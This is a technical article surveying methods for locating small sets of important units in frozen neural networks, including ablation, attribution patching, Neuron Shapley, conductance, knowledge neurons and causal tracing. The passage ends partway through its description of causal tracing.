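# Finding a small set of important units in a fixed neural network

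## What it means to find a few important units in a fixed network

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions. Training adjusts the weights, which are the numbers the network multiplies by. After training, the weights stay the same, so the network is a fixed function. Anyone with the file can read every weight, but will learn almost nothing from the weights alone about how the function produces its output. Interpretability researchers try to work this out. In one branch of their research, called localisation, they search for the few internal parts that matter for one behaviour, such as naming the right capital city, refusing a dangerous request, or repeating the same phrase without end.

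A short list of important parts is useful because a person can study fifty parts by hand but not half a million. An engineer who knows which parts drive a fault can also switch them off without retraining the model or changing the rest of it. The network is frozen during the search, meaning that its weights stay fixed while researchers score and select parts. A unit is any internal component that a researcher can switch off or alter on its own. This definition is deliberately broad so that it covers both image networks and language models. Researchers use even the word "neuron" broadly. For example, *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) uses it for a single dimension of the output of any component.

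### Layers, units and the residual stream

In an image network, the usual unit is a filter, a small pattern detector that the network sweeps across the picture. Most language models are transformers, which are built differently. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its own output to it, so the final vector is a sum of all the layers' outputs.

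A transformer layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between token positions using several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head can count as a unit. The feed-forward block, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) studied language models in which MLP blocks hold about two thirds of the parameters. Most searches for small sets of units in language models take place in MLP blocks.

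An MLP neuron is one hidden unit of that block. In the older, plain design it takes a weighted sum of the residual stream (after a rescaling step), adds a constant, and passes the result through a nonlinear function. Many recent models use a gated design with two weighted sums:

aᵢ = φ(gᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · x)

Here x is the rescaled residual vector, gᵢ and uᵢ are the two weight vectors of neuron i, and φ is a function that stays near zero for clearly negative inputs and roughly copies positive ones. The first factor works as a gate on the second. The result aᵢ is the neuron's activation, a single number at each token position. The block then computes

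output = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

where dᵢ is the output vector of neuron i, as long as the residual stream and the same for every input. A neuron can therefore only push the residual stream along one fixed line, harder or softer, forwards or backwards. Setting aᵢ to zero takes the term aᵢdᵢ out of the sum and changes nothing else in that block. Neurons in the same block do not read one another, so any interplay between them has to arise further on.

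A neuron that is important for one behaviour can also be important for many others. Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons in early layers that each fire for a wide range of unrelated word fragments.

### The problem stated formally

Take a frozen network, a set of inputs, and a measurement B that turns the behaviour into a number. B might be the probability of the correct answer, or the gap between the raw scores (logits) of a right and a wrong answer. Write B(∅) for its value in the untouched network, and B(S) for its value after someone alters all the units in a set S and lets the later layers recompute. The task is then:

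find the smallest set S for which |B(S) − B(∅)| ≥ τ

with the threshold τ chosen beforehand. The definition leaves open how to alter a unit, and this choice affects the answer more than one might expect. Ablation replaces the activation with zero or with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for most units. Activation patching instead inserts the value that the unit took on another input or in another model.

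One example is the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" identifies the units that handle the landmark. Patching in activations from an Italian version of the prompt identifies the units that register the language, but may miss those that recall the fact. Ablation removes everything a unit carries, so it identifies both the landmark and language units. Which units count as important therefore depends on the contrast the researcher chooses, and a list of them is hard to interpret without knowing that contrast.

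"Smallest" can mean either minimal or minimum. A set is minimal if no proper subset of it would do the same job, and minimum if no set in the network does the job with fewer units. A minimal set can be far larger than a minimum one. Published work seldom establishes either. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically test whether a collection of components is enough, without claiming that it is the smallest. Formal tests for minimality can also fail. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván examined one widely used set of criteria for circuits (subnetworks that carry out a task) and constructed circuits that pass as minimal even though a smaller circuit also passes.

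### Predictive, necessary and sufficient

A unit can be important in at least three senses. It is predictive if its activation indicates whether the behaviour or feature of interest is present. It is necessary if removing it makes the behaviour fail. A set of units is sufficient if the behaviour survives when only those units are kept, or if inserting their activations into a run that would otherwise lack the behaviour produces it.

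A unit can predict the correct output without being necessary to the network. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky trained a tiny network with four inputs whose correlations with the correct output were 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. Removing the first input raised the error by 5.36, while removing any of the others barely changed it. The input with correlation 0.6 would rank second in a search for predictive units, and training had given it a sizeable weight, yet the network could do without it.

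Large networks contain many units whose activity accompanies a behaviour without driving it. Sajjad and colleagues note in their survey that methods for finding neurons that carry a concept do not by themselves show that the model's predictions depend on those neurons.

A unit can also be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient for it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using two parts. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". Corrupting either part breaks the completion, so both are necessary. If we instead run the model on random words and restore only the neuron's clean activation, "Prize" comes back, because that activation already contains the result of everything upstream. Restoring only the head does nothing. A researcher who tested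 only by restoration would therefore attribute the whole behaviour to the neuron and miss the head, which removal would reveal.

"Supplying" and "keeping" are therefore different standards of sufficiency. Supplying the neuron's clean value relies on what the head has already computed, whereas keeping only the neuron and ablating everything else, including the head, would fail. Researchers who claim sufficiency should specify which of these they did.

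Neuroscientists use other names for the same two ideas. A set of neurons is "vital" if silencing it abolishes a behaviour, and a circuit is "degenerate" if it sustains the behaviour when all other neurons are silenced. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2020) cites a fruit-fly experiment in which suppressing a single pair of neurons eliminated certain feeding behaviours. This is strong evidence that the pair is necessary, but it doesn't show how many other neurons feeding requires.

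### Four ways to score a unit

There are too many sets of units to try them all, so nearly all searches score each unit and take the units with the highest scores. Four scores are common. They differ in which sense of "important" they measure and in how much compute they need, which is naturally counted in passes through the network. A forward pass runs the network once on an input. A backward pass applies the chain rule from the output back to the start of the network, and gives the slope (gradient) of B with respect to every activation.

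Exact ablation, the direct approach, scores unit i by B({i}) − B(∅), the change after altering that unit alone. This score measures the necessity of a single unit. It takes one forward pass per unit per input, plus one run of the unaltered network to compute B(∅). Any run that actually alters a unit or a set of units is an exact test.

Gradient times activation estimates the same quantity. If B were linear in aᵢ, setting aᵢ to zero would change B by exactly −aᵢ × ∂B/∂aᵢ. For patching, which replaces aᵢ with a′ᵢ, the estimate is (a′ᵢ − aᵢ) × ∂B/∂aᵢ. Estimates of this type are called attribution scores, and the patching version is called attribution patching. One forward and one backward pass give the ablation estimate for all units at once. Patching needs a second forward pass to collect the replacement values, so it takes two forward passes and one backward pass, as *Attribution Patching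 Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) states.

The difference in mean activation scores units without using gradients. The researcher runs two sets of inputs, such as prompts that trigger the behaviour and prompts that do not, and subtracts each unit's average activation on one set from its average on the other. This takes one forward pass per input to score all the units. The score measures only whether a unit's activation predicts the behaviour.

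Probe weight also measures prediction. A probe is a small classifier trained on recorded activations to detect a feature of the input, and a unit's score is the size of its weight in the probe. A sparse probe has a penalty or limit that restricts it to a few units. The network again runs forward once per input, and fitting the classifier takes extra computing but no further passes. Choosing the best k units out of d for a probe is a hard combinatorial problem. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the neurons with the largest differences in mean activation, then either removed more over repeated fits or, for small k, found the best set exactly. When several units carry nearly the same signal, small changes in the fit can change which of them are chosen.

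Scoring units in this way goes back to network pruning, the removal of unneeded parts to make a network smaller. In 1989 Mozer and Smolensky defined a unit's relevance as the error without it minus the error with it. Measuring this for every unit took too much computation, so they replaced it with a derivative. They imagined a gate on each unit, set to 1 in normal use and 0 for removal, and took minus the slope of the error at 1. Since the gate multiplies the activation, this is minus the gradient times the activation, the same attribution score that researchers use now. They found that with squared error the slope nearly vanishes on cases that the network already gets right. On a toy task, a unit that handled fifteen cases scored 0.029, below the 0.033 of a unit that handled one. With absolute error, the first unit scored 1.49 and the second 0.17. A year later Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in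 *Optimal Brain Damage*, scored single weights instead of units. The slope of the error is close to zero at the end of training, so they used the curvature, and they added up the separate effects as if deletions did not interact. On a digit recogniser with 2,578 free parameters, the predicted damage matched the real damage for about the first 800 deletions but not beyond. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, included the interactions and reported that the simpler method often removes the wrong weights. Pruners could at least retrain after each cut to compensate for a bad choice, which is not possible in a frozen network.

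*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) splits the error in the gradient estimate into a large part that comes from curvature and a smaller remainder. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) compares estimates with exact patching in language models of up to 12 billion parameters, and finds two ways an important unit can receive a low score. The unit may feed into a function that is flat at its present value, so the slope is near zero even though a large change would matter. Or its direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers may almost cancel, so a small error in either one makes the estimate of their sum unreliable. Undeservedly low scores do more harm than undeservedly high ones, because the exact test that would expose the error is run only on units with high scores. Kramár and colleagues suggest patching random subsets of the rejected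 units, which gives a statistical limit on the size of what the search has missed.

For single MLP neurons, recent evidence is fairly reassuring about the ranking of estimated effects but less so about their sizes. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) measured the effects of 256 neurons exactly in each tested layer of Gemma-2-9B. Some of these neurons formed a representative sample, whose typical error was used to adjust the estimates for the rest. This cut the average error by 17 to 26 percent compared with spending the same time checking the highest-scoring neurons, though both methods found nearly all of the ten largest effects. Reducing the error to 1 percent by checking alone took 2,416 exact measurements per layer on sentences where the model must pick the right name, but 32 on subject-verb agreement.

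### What a search costs

Google's Gemma 4 E4B, a small language model with downloadable weights, has 42 layers, according to *Primers • Gemma 4*, and 10,240 MLP neurons per layer, according to its configuration file on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. That makes 430,080 neurons. The table counts passes for one input to a network of this size and leaves out the untouched run, which every method needs. The times assume twenty passes a second, only to give a sense of scale.

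| Search | Passes per input | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate every pair of neurons | 92,484,188,160 | 147 years |
| Ablate every neuron singly | 430,080 | 6 hours |
| Ablate each layer, then each neuron of one chosen layer | 42 + 10,240 = 10,282 | 9 minutes |
| Ablate each layer, score by one backward pass, test 50 candidates | 42 + 1 + 50 = 93 | 5 seconds |
| Score all layers by one backward pass, test 50 candidates | 1 + 50 = 51 | 3 seconds |

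These figures assume that an ablation silences a neuron at every token position. Ablating each position separately multiplies the number of single ablations by the length of the prompt. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron-and-position combinations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

Searches that begin with whole layers are staged searches, which first narrow the candidates, often to a few layers, and then select units among them. As a rule of thumb, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with coarse components and moving to finer ones. If the second stage consists of exact ablations, the saving is large, about 42-fold in the table. The case for narrowing first is much weaker with gradients, because a single backward pass scores the neurons of all 42 layers at once, and restricting it to one layer saves almost nothing. Narrowing can still save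 exact tests by shortening the list of candidates worth checking. If the list stays at 50, the layer stage adds 42 passes and saves none. Without that stage, the same total of 93 passes would allow one backward pass and 92 exact tests spread over the whole network.

Anyone who ablates whole layers still has a reason to do so exactly rather than estimate the effect from gradients. Kramár and colleagues expect gradient estimates to work better on small components than on whole layers, because removing a layer is a large change and the network's response to it is less linear.

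The network has 92 billion pairs of neurons and vastly more sets of fifty. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, show that no efficient algorithm exists for the general problem of finding a small important set, unless P = NP. For plain MLP networks, finding a set of at most a given size whose ablation changes the output is NP-hard, even for a single input. Finding a sufficient set of bounded size is also NP-hard. Approximate versions of the smallest-set problem are intractable as well, under all five notions of approximation they considered. By contrast, neurons that respond selectively, firing above a threshold on one set of inputs and below it on another, can be found in polynomial time.

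These are worst-case results, and the problem could be easier for a particular trained network. Adolfi and colleagues doubt this on the evidence so far, but they also identify a weaker goal that can always be achieved: a sufficient set in which at least one unit is known to be indispensable. If units are deleted one at a time until the output changes, the set just before the last deletion was sufficient, and the last unit deleted was indispensable to it. The other units in the set may be unnecessary. They argue that a popular method of automated circuit discovery, which removes components one at a time whenever the damage is small, is well suited to finding sets of this kind, and that this helps explain why its circuits often contain superfluous parts.

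### How redundancy and interaction mislead single-unit scores

Selecting units by their individual scores can give the wrong set, even if every score is exact. Two toy networks with two units each show this.

Let the output be max(a, b), with a = 1 and b = 0.9. Ablating a lowers the output by 0.1, and ablating b doesn't change it, so by exact ablation neither unit seems to matter much. But the two units are redundant, and ablating both lowers the output from 1 to 0, which is ten times the sum of the separate effects. Gradient times activation gives a the full score of 1, because the output follows a exactly for small changes, and gives b a score of 0. A search by gradient would therefore select a, and the exact test would then reject it.

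Now let the output be a × b, with a = 2 and b = 3. Ablating either unit takes the output from 6 to 0, so each has an effect of 6, and its gradient score is also 6. But ablating both lowers the output by only 6, so a search that removes the two highest-scoring units gains nothing from removing the second. If we instead start from a = b = 0 and restore one unit at a time, both units score zero, because neither produces any output without the other. This dependence between units is called interaction. It is not unusual, because a gated MLP neuron multiplies two sums together, and different earlier units may feed each sum.

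Real transformers also have redundancy. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, ablating an attention head that copies the correct name to the output causes a backup head to take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such compensation restored about 70 percent of the lost effect. Ablation then reveals only about 30 percent of the component's real contribution, which is often still visible but could easily fall below a cut-off.

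The toy networks also show how necessity and sufficiency mirror each other. Breaking max(a, b) requires removing both units, while keeping either one preserves it. Breaking a × b requires removing only one unit, while preserving it requires keeping both. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that, in general, the smallest sufficient set is the smallest set that shares a unit with every "blocking set", meaning every set whose removal breaks the behaviour. Likewise, the smallest blocking set is the smallest set that shares a unit with every sufficient set. The proof assumes that adding units to a sufficient set never breaks the behaviour, but some networks violate this condition. If the output is a − b and a = b, removing either unit changes the result and removing both restores it. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) gives a small network with this property.

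Because units can interact, the selected units need to be tested as a set, by ablating all of them together and, separately, by keeping only them. Some methods also account for interactions when scoring each unit. Shapley values, for example, average a unit's effect over many combinations of the other units. Removing any fifty units may do some damage, so a joint test needs a comparison. This is usually a matched random control, which applies the same intervention to an equal number of randomly chosen units from the same layers. If ablating the random units does as much harm as ablating the selected ones, the search has not identified units that are especially important.

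Redundancy also means that two successful searches can select different units. The standard measure of agreement between two selections is Jaccard overlap, the number of units they share divided by the number in at least one of them. Two selections of 50 that share 25 have an overlap of 25/75, or one third. In the max(a, b) network, one search may return a and another b, giving an overlap of zero even though either unit alone suffices. *ApproxBrain* (2026), a study of simulated networks built on the wiring of real nervous systems, rejects Jaccard overlap with a single reference circuit as a main measure of success because sufficient circuits are generally not unique. Low overlap between two searches can mean that one of them failed or that the network has more than one way to do the job, and distinguishing these cases requires exact tests on both sets.

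## Image classifiers: scoring filters by Shapley value

An image classifier sorts pictures into classes such as "zebra" or "bedroom". Some of its filters respond strongly to one class and weakly to all the others. These filters are easy to describe, so people trying to explain a network tended to start with them. In 2018, researchers at DeepMind tested whether networks depend more on these selective units than on the rest.

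### The 2018 dispute over selective units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, gave each unit a selectivity score:

selectivity = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

Here m₁ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and m₂ is its average over all other classes. The score is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that is active on only one. They then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's error on test images rose. They did this in a small MLP that classifies handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer network for the thousand classes of ImageNet.

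The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095 in the digit network. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so selective filters were, if anything, less important. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers. In the ImageNet network, removing selective filters did no more harm than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues concluded that explaining a network through its highly selective units may be misleading.

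In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied by ablating single units as before, but measuring accuracy separately for each class. They used AlexNet and ResNet18, two standard image networks. Removing an AlexNet unit that responds to beds lowers accuracy over 365 kinds of scene only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but it lowers accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. The overall figure barely changes because it averages over all classes, so a 23-point loss in one class lowers it by only 0.06 points. For more than half of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowers accuracy on some class by more than 10 points.

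With 365 classes and 200 test images in each, the worst-hit class will lose some accuracy by chance alone. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by rotating the layer's activations at random and ablating the resulting directions, each of which mixes many units. Ablating real units lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class more than ablating these mixtures did. They also removed units in sequence, each time choosing the one whose removal most lowered accuracy on a given class. Removing ten units this way lowered the class's accuracy by more than 40 points on average, while removing random units barely changed it.

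The two sets of results are compatible. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selectivity is a poor guide to overall damage, but found that it does help predict damage to the worst-hit class. The remaining disagreement was over how much it helps. In *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) described the correlation between selectivity and damage to the worst-hit class as significant but fairly weak, with a magnitude of about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant. Selectivity is therefore useful evidence of a unit's importance, but it is a poor basis for a search.

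In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) later trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. Pushing selectivity nearly to zero reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by only about 2 percent. Training can evidently produce good networks without selective units, but a frozen network that already has them may still depend on them.

Most of the evidence on both sides came from removing one unit at a time, which can miss a unit's importance if another unit compensates for its removal.

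### The Shapley value of a filter

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, addressed this with an idea from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings fairly when each player's worth depends on who else is playing. Here the players are filters. The winnings, V(S), are the network's performance when only the filters in the set S work normally and every other filter is stuck at its average output. Among n filters, the Shapley value of filter i is

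φᵢ = (1/n) × Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. Equivalently, if we switch the filters on one by one in a random order and credit each with the resulting change in performance, a filter's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. This is the only way to divide the total that gives nothing to a filter that never makes a difference, gives equal shares to interchangeable filters, and adds each filter's shares when two performance measures are added.

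In the max(a, b) network, with a = 1 and b = 0.9, the units can come on in only two orders. If a comes on first, it adds 1 to the output and b adds 0. If b comes on first, it adds 0.9 and a adds the remaining 0.1. The Shapley values are the averages, 0.55 for a and 0.45 for b, which add up to the full output of 1. Single ablation gave a only 0.1 and b nothing, because it tests each unit with the other one present. The Shapley value also includes the case where the other unit is missing, in which b adds 0.9.

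Sharing credit can leave a short list without any filter that does an important job. If ten identical filters can each do the job alone, each gets a tenth of the credit, and all ten may rank below a filter that does something less important but that no other filter can do.

### Estimating the values by sampling

Inception-v3, the ImageNet classifier that Ghorbani and Zou studied, has 17,216 filters, far too many to compute their Shapley values exactly. Their algorithm draws a random ordering, starts from the full network and removes the filters in that order. After each removal, it measures accuracy on a random batch of 128 images and credits the drop to the filter just removed. It then averages each filter's credits over many orderings.

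Removing about 10 percent of Inception-v3's filters at random breaks the network, so evaluating the rest of each ordering is wasted effort. The algorithm therefore stops once accuracy falls below a set floor and gives the remaining filters zero credit for that ordering. This reduces computation roughly tenfold.

Because of the early collapse, the toy network's result also applies less strongly to Inception-v3. Nearly all of a filter's credit comes from removals made while about 90 percent of the network is still intact. A filter and its backup are seldom both in the first tenth of a random ordering, so a backup in Inception-v3 will get a much smaller share of the credit than b got above. This would be true even without truncation, since removing filters from a network that has already collapsed has little effect on its performance.

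The last saving comes from a multi-armed bandit, a standard method for finding the best of many options from noisy trials. The user chooses how many top filters to find (Ghorbani and Zou chose 100). The algorithm keeps a confidence interval around each filter's value and continues to sample only the filters whose interval contains the current 100th-largest value, because the rest are already clearly inside or outside the top 100. On SqueezeNet, a network of 2,976 filters trained to classify faces by gender, this took 8.7 percent of the samples that plain averaging needed, and the values from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.988.

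Plain averaging was so slow partly because the confidence intervals are very conservative. With the settings Ghorbani and Zou used, shrinking an interval to their tolerance of 0.0001 takes at least about 70,000 samples per filter, even if every sample is identical.

The full run on Inception-v3 used 3,000 orderings and took 21 hours on 100 machines. Ghorbani and Zou estimate that it required about 45 million forward passes, each on a batch of images. Based on their other figures, the total was probably closer to 4.5 million, since most orderings ended before the 1,500th removal. Even the lower total is hundreds of times the 17,216 passes needed to ablate every filter once on one batch.

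### What happens when the top filters go

Ghorbani and Zou scored the filters on half of ImageNet's validation images and tested removals on the other half. Accuracy fell from 74 percent to 38 percent when they removed the 10 highest-scoring filters, and to 8 percent when they removed the top 20. Without the top 30, the network did no better than guessing. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy.

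This is strong evidence that the 30 filters are necessary as a set, though the random control could be stronger. The top filters lie disproportionately in early layers, where Morcos and colleagues had found that ablation generally does more damage, but Ghorbani and Zou drew their random filters from the whole network. A control matched by layer would show how much of the effect comes from the ranking and how much from depth. The 30 filters are almost certainly not sufficient, because the network fails when a random tenth of its filters is removed. Many of the important early filters detect simple features such as colour and stripes, which nearly every later computation uses.

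The method can also target a single class, which connects it to the 2018 dispute. Ghorbani and Zou tested it on zebras, carousels, police vans and dumbbells, using accuracy on each class as V and setting aside the filters that mattered most for overall accuracy. Removing the 40 highest-ranked remaining filters badly damaged recognition of the class but left overall performance intact. Removing filters by Shapley ranking did more damage per filter than removing them by single-ablation ranking. This comparison is informative because both scores are computed by actually removing filters and differ mainly in which other filters are present when each one is removed.

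A negative Shapley value identifies a filter that lowers the network's performance. Ghorbani and Zou removed from the SqueezeNet face classifier the filters that most reduced accuracy on a test set balanced by race and gender. Accuracy on the faces of black women rose from 54.7 to 81.9 percent without retraining.

### Comparison with conductance

The main competing method, also based on gradients, came from *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018). They wanted to fix a weakness of ordinary gradient scores, which drop to zero when a unit feeds a function that has gone flat. For example, if the output rises with a unit's value y until y reaches 1 and then stays level, the unit gets a score of zero at y = 2.

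Their score, conductance, follows a straight path from a blank input, such as a black image, to the real one. With α as the position along the path, from 0 to 1, and F as the network's output, it is

conductance of y = ∫ (∂F/∂y) × (dy/dα) dα

Conductance adds up how much each small change in y moved the output along the way. This includes changes made before the output went flat, so y gets full credit. The conductances of all units in one layer add up to the total change in output.

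Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on 100 ImageNet images, using an earlier Inception network with 5,484 filters. For each image they ablated the filters with the highest conductance until the predicted label changed. This took 3.7 filters on average and never more than 16. When they chose filters by an earlier gradient score, internal influence, removing the top ten changed the label for only 5 of the 100 images.

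The figure of 3.7 is not comparable with the 30 filters of Neuron Shapley. It refers to a fresh selection for each image, and the label only had to change, perhaps to a similar breed of dog. Thirty filters, chosen once, destroyed the classification of everything. Ghorbani and Zou ran both methods on the same tasks:

| Test | Shapley value | Conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Filters removed to reduce Inception-v3 to chance | 30 | about 60 |
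| Accuracy on carousels without the top 10 class filters | 20% | 64% |
| Accuracy on carousels without the top 20 class filters | 8% | 40% |
| Accuracy on the balanced face set after removing harmful filters (84.9% before) | 91.7% | 88.7% |
| Running time for the overall ranking | 21 hours | 19 hours |

The carousel test is the fairest comparison because both methods used 25 images. For the overall ranking, conductance used 100 images and Shapley sampling used 25,000. Shapley sampling also directly measures accuracy, which is the metric used in the test.

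A more fundamental reason to expect a difference is that conductance follows one path, along which all the units change together. If a and b in the toy network grow in proportion from zero, a is larger than b along the whole path, so a receives all the conductance and b receives none.

The similar running times are misleading because Ghorbani and Zou computed conductance separately for each filter. The term dy/dα is the rate at which a unit's activation changes along the path, and one can compute it for every unit at once. With their 50 steps per image, about 50 forward and backward passes would score all the filters for that image.

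### Why the method remains costly for language models

Later researchers mostly kept the sampling algorithm and applied it to other units. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) used it to find attention heads that harm multilingual models and ended each run once fewer than half the heads remained. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) used the same cut-off and stopped sampling a head once it was clear whether its value was positive or negative. Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026), in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, still applied the method to image filters and warned that the computation it requires may become a bottleneck in very large models.

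Others reduced the number of combinations. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models*, scored the 32 layers of LLaMA-7B by switching off only a layer and its near neighbours. This took 512 evaluations instead of 4.3 billion, but the scores ignore whether a layer can compensate for the loss of a distant one. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) counted only the effects of single heads and pairs of heads. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, ran the language model on a sample of layer combinations and trained a small network to predict the rest. They also found that the best pair of layers to delete did not include the layer that was safest to delete alone, though the gain from choosing that pair was slight.

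The units in these language-model studies are heads or whole layers, which number from dozens to perhaps a few thousand. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, scored the 256 experts of Mixtral 8x7B, which are alternative feed-forward blocks that the model switches between. Evaluating a thousand orderings took almost nine days on one high-end graphics processor, even with the weights compressed to 4 bits. Removing the 40 highest-ranked experts cut accuracy on school mathematics problems from about 65 percent to zero, while removing 70 low-ranked experts lowered accuracy by 14 percent.

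Gemma 4 E4B has 430,080 MLP neurons, far more than Inception-v3 has filters. At twenty passes a second, a thousand full orderings of them would take about 249 days for a single prompt. If truncation cut that by nine tenths, as it did for Inception-v3, the run would still take 25 days. Counting only single neurons and pairs would take far longer still. Shapley values add up to the network's total performance, so the average neuron accounts for only about two millionths of it, far below the tolerance that Ghorbani and Zou used for filters. A few neurons may have values well above that average, but they would have to be distinguished from hundreds of thousands of others.

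Even conductance often takes too much compute for large models. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) derives its score from conductance but drops the path integral, because repeated passes take too much compute in models of 4 to 20 billion parameters. It instead multiplies the activation by a single gradient, which brings back the problem that conductance was meant to solve. It then ablates the top-ranked neurons to check the ranking.

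## Factual recall: knowledge neurons and causal tracing

A language model that completes "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin" must store that fact somewhere in its weights. One research group searched for such facts neuron by neuron in 2021, and another searched layer by layer in 2022. Both drew on a proposal by Mor Geva and colleagues that an MLP block works like a lookup table, in which each neuron has a key (the pattern of text it responds to) and a value (its output vector). If facts are entries in such a table, each might occupy only a few neurons.

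### How the search for knowledge neurons works

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) searched the MLP neurons of BERT-base, an early Google model trained to fill in blanks. It has 12 layers of 3,072 MLP neurons, or 36,864. Their data covered 27,738 facts, with about nine differently worded prompts for each. They scored neurons in every layer, but only at the position of the blank, where the model predicts the answer.

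The score comes from integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradient along a path, as conductance does. Here the path runs from zero to the neuron's actual activation aᵢ:

score of neuron i = aᵢ × ∫₀¹ P′ᵢ(αaᵢ) dα

Here P′ᵢ(αaᵢ) is the slope of the correct answer's probability with respect to neuron i when its activation is αaᵢ. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps.

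Read literally, this formula is a slow way to do an exact ablation. The integral of a slope is the total change, so the score equals the probability with the neuron at its actual value minus the probability with the neuron at zero, which a single extra forward pass would also give. Moving each neuron separately would take 36,864 × 20 × 9, or about 6.6 million, gradient computations per fact. Dai and colleagues report an average of 13.3 seconds per fact, so they must have moved many neurons at once. The scores then divide the effect of setting the whole group to zero among its neurons, much as conductance does, and a neuron's score can differ from the effect of setting it alone to zero.

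For each prompt, the search keeps neurons that score at least a fifth as high as the top neuron. It then keeps only the neurons that pass this threshold in most prompts for the same fact. These prompts share the fact but differ in grammar and vocabulary, so the second filter should remove neurons that respond to the wording. The researchers initially set "most" at 70 percent of the prompts, then raised or lowered it in steps of 5 percentage points until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five.

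The procedure selected an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. It guaranteed a result in that range, so the number doesn't measure how compactly BERT stores a fact, although it is sometimes read that way. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts with the same relation, such as two facts about capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared 0.09. Some of the neurons selected for Dublin may therefore have more to do with capitals in general than with Dublin itself.

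### What suppression and amplification showed

Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 percent. Dai and colleagues also used the same procedure to select neurons scored by raw activation. Suppressing those neurons lowered the probability by only 1.5 percent, and amplifying them lowered it by 1.3 percent.

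An effect this large from about four of 36,864 neurons is striking, but it is far from showing that those neurons are necessary. If the model gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.8, a 29 percent reduction leaves 0.57, so "Dublin" is still the top answer. The comparison with the most active neurons is also weak, because those neurons were largely the same from fact to fact and there was little reason to expect them to matter much for any particular one. A matched random control would have been more useful.

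Dai and colleagues did use random neurons for comparison in a second test, where they tried to change facts. They subtracted the old answer's word vector from the knowledge neurons' output vectors and added eight times the new answer's word vector. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4 percent of cases, compared with none when they edited the same number of random neurons. This confirms that the knowledge neurons are active on the right prompts and can influence the answer. It is weaker evidence that they stored the old fact, because any active neuron near the output could carry a new word in the same way, while a nearly inactive random neuron could not.

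Their evidence that the neurons are predictive is better. On web texts that mention both parts of a fact, with the answer blanked out, the neurons' average activation was 0.485. On texts that mention only the subject it was 0.019, and on random texts it was −0.018. None of these texts were used to select the neurons.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, started with layers and token positions instead of neurons. Their main model was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and writes text from left to right. Causal tracing, their method, is a form of activation patching that uses three runs:

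1. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model can no longer tell what the sentence is about.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one clean state, at one layer and one token position, and let the later layers recompute.

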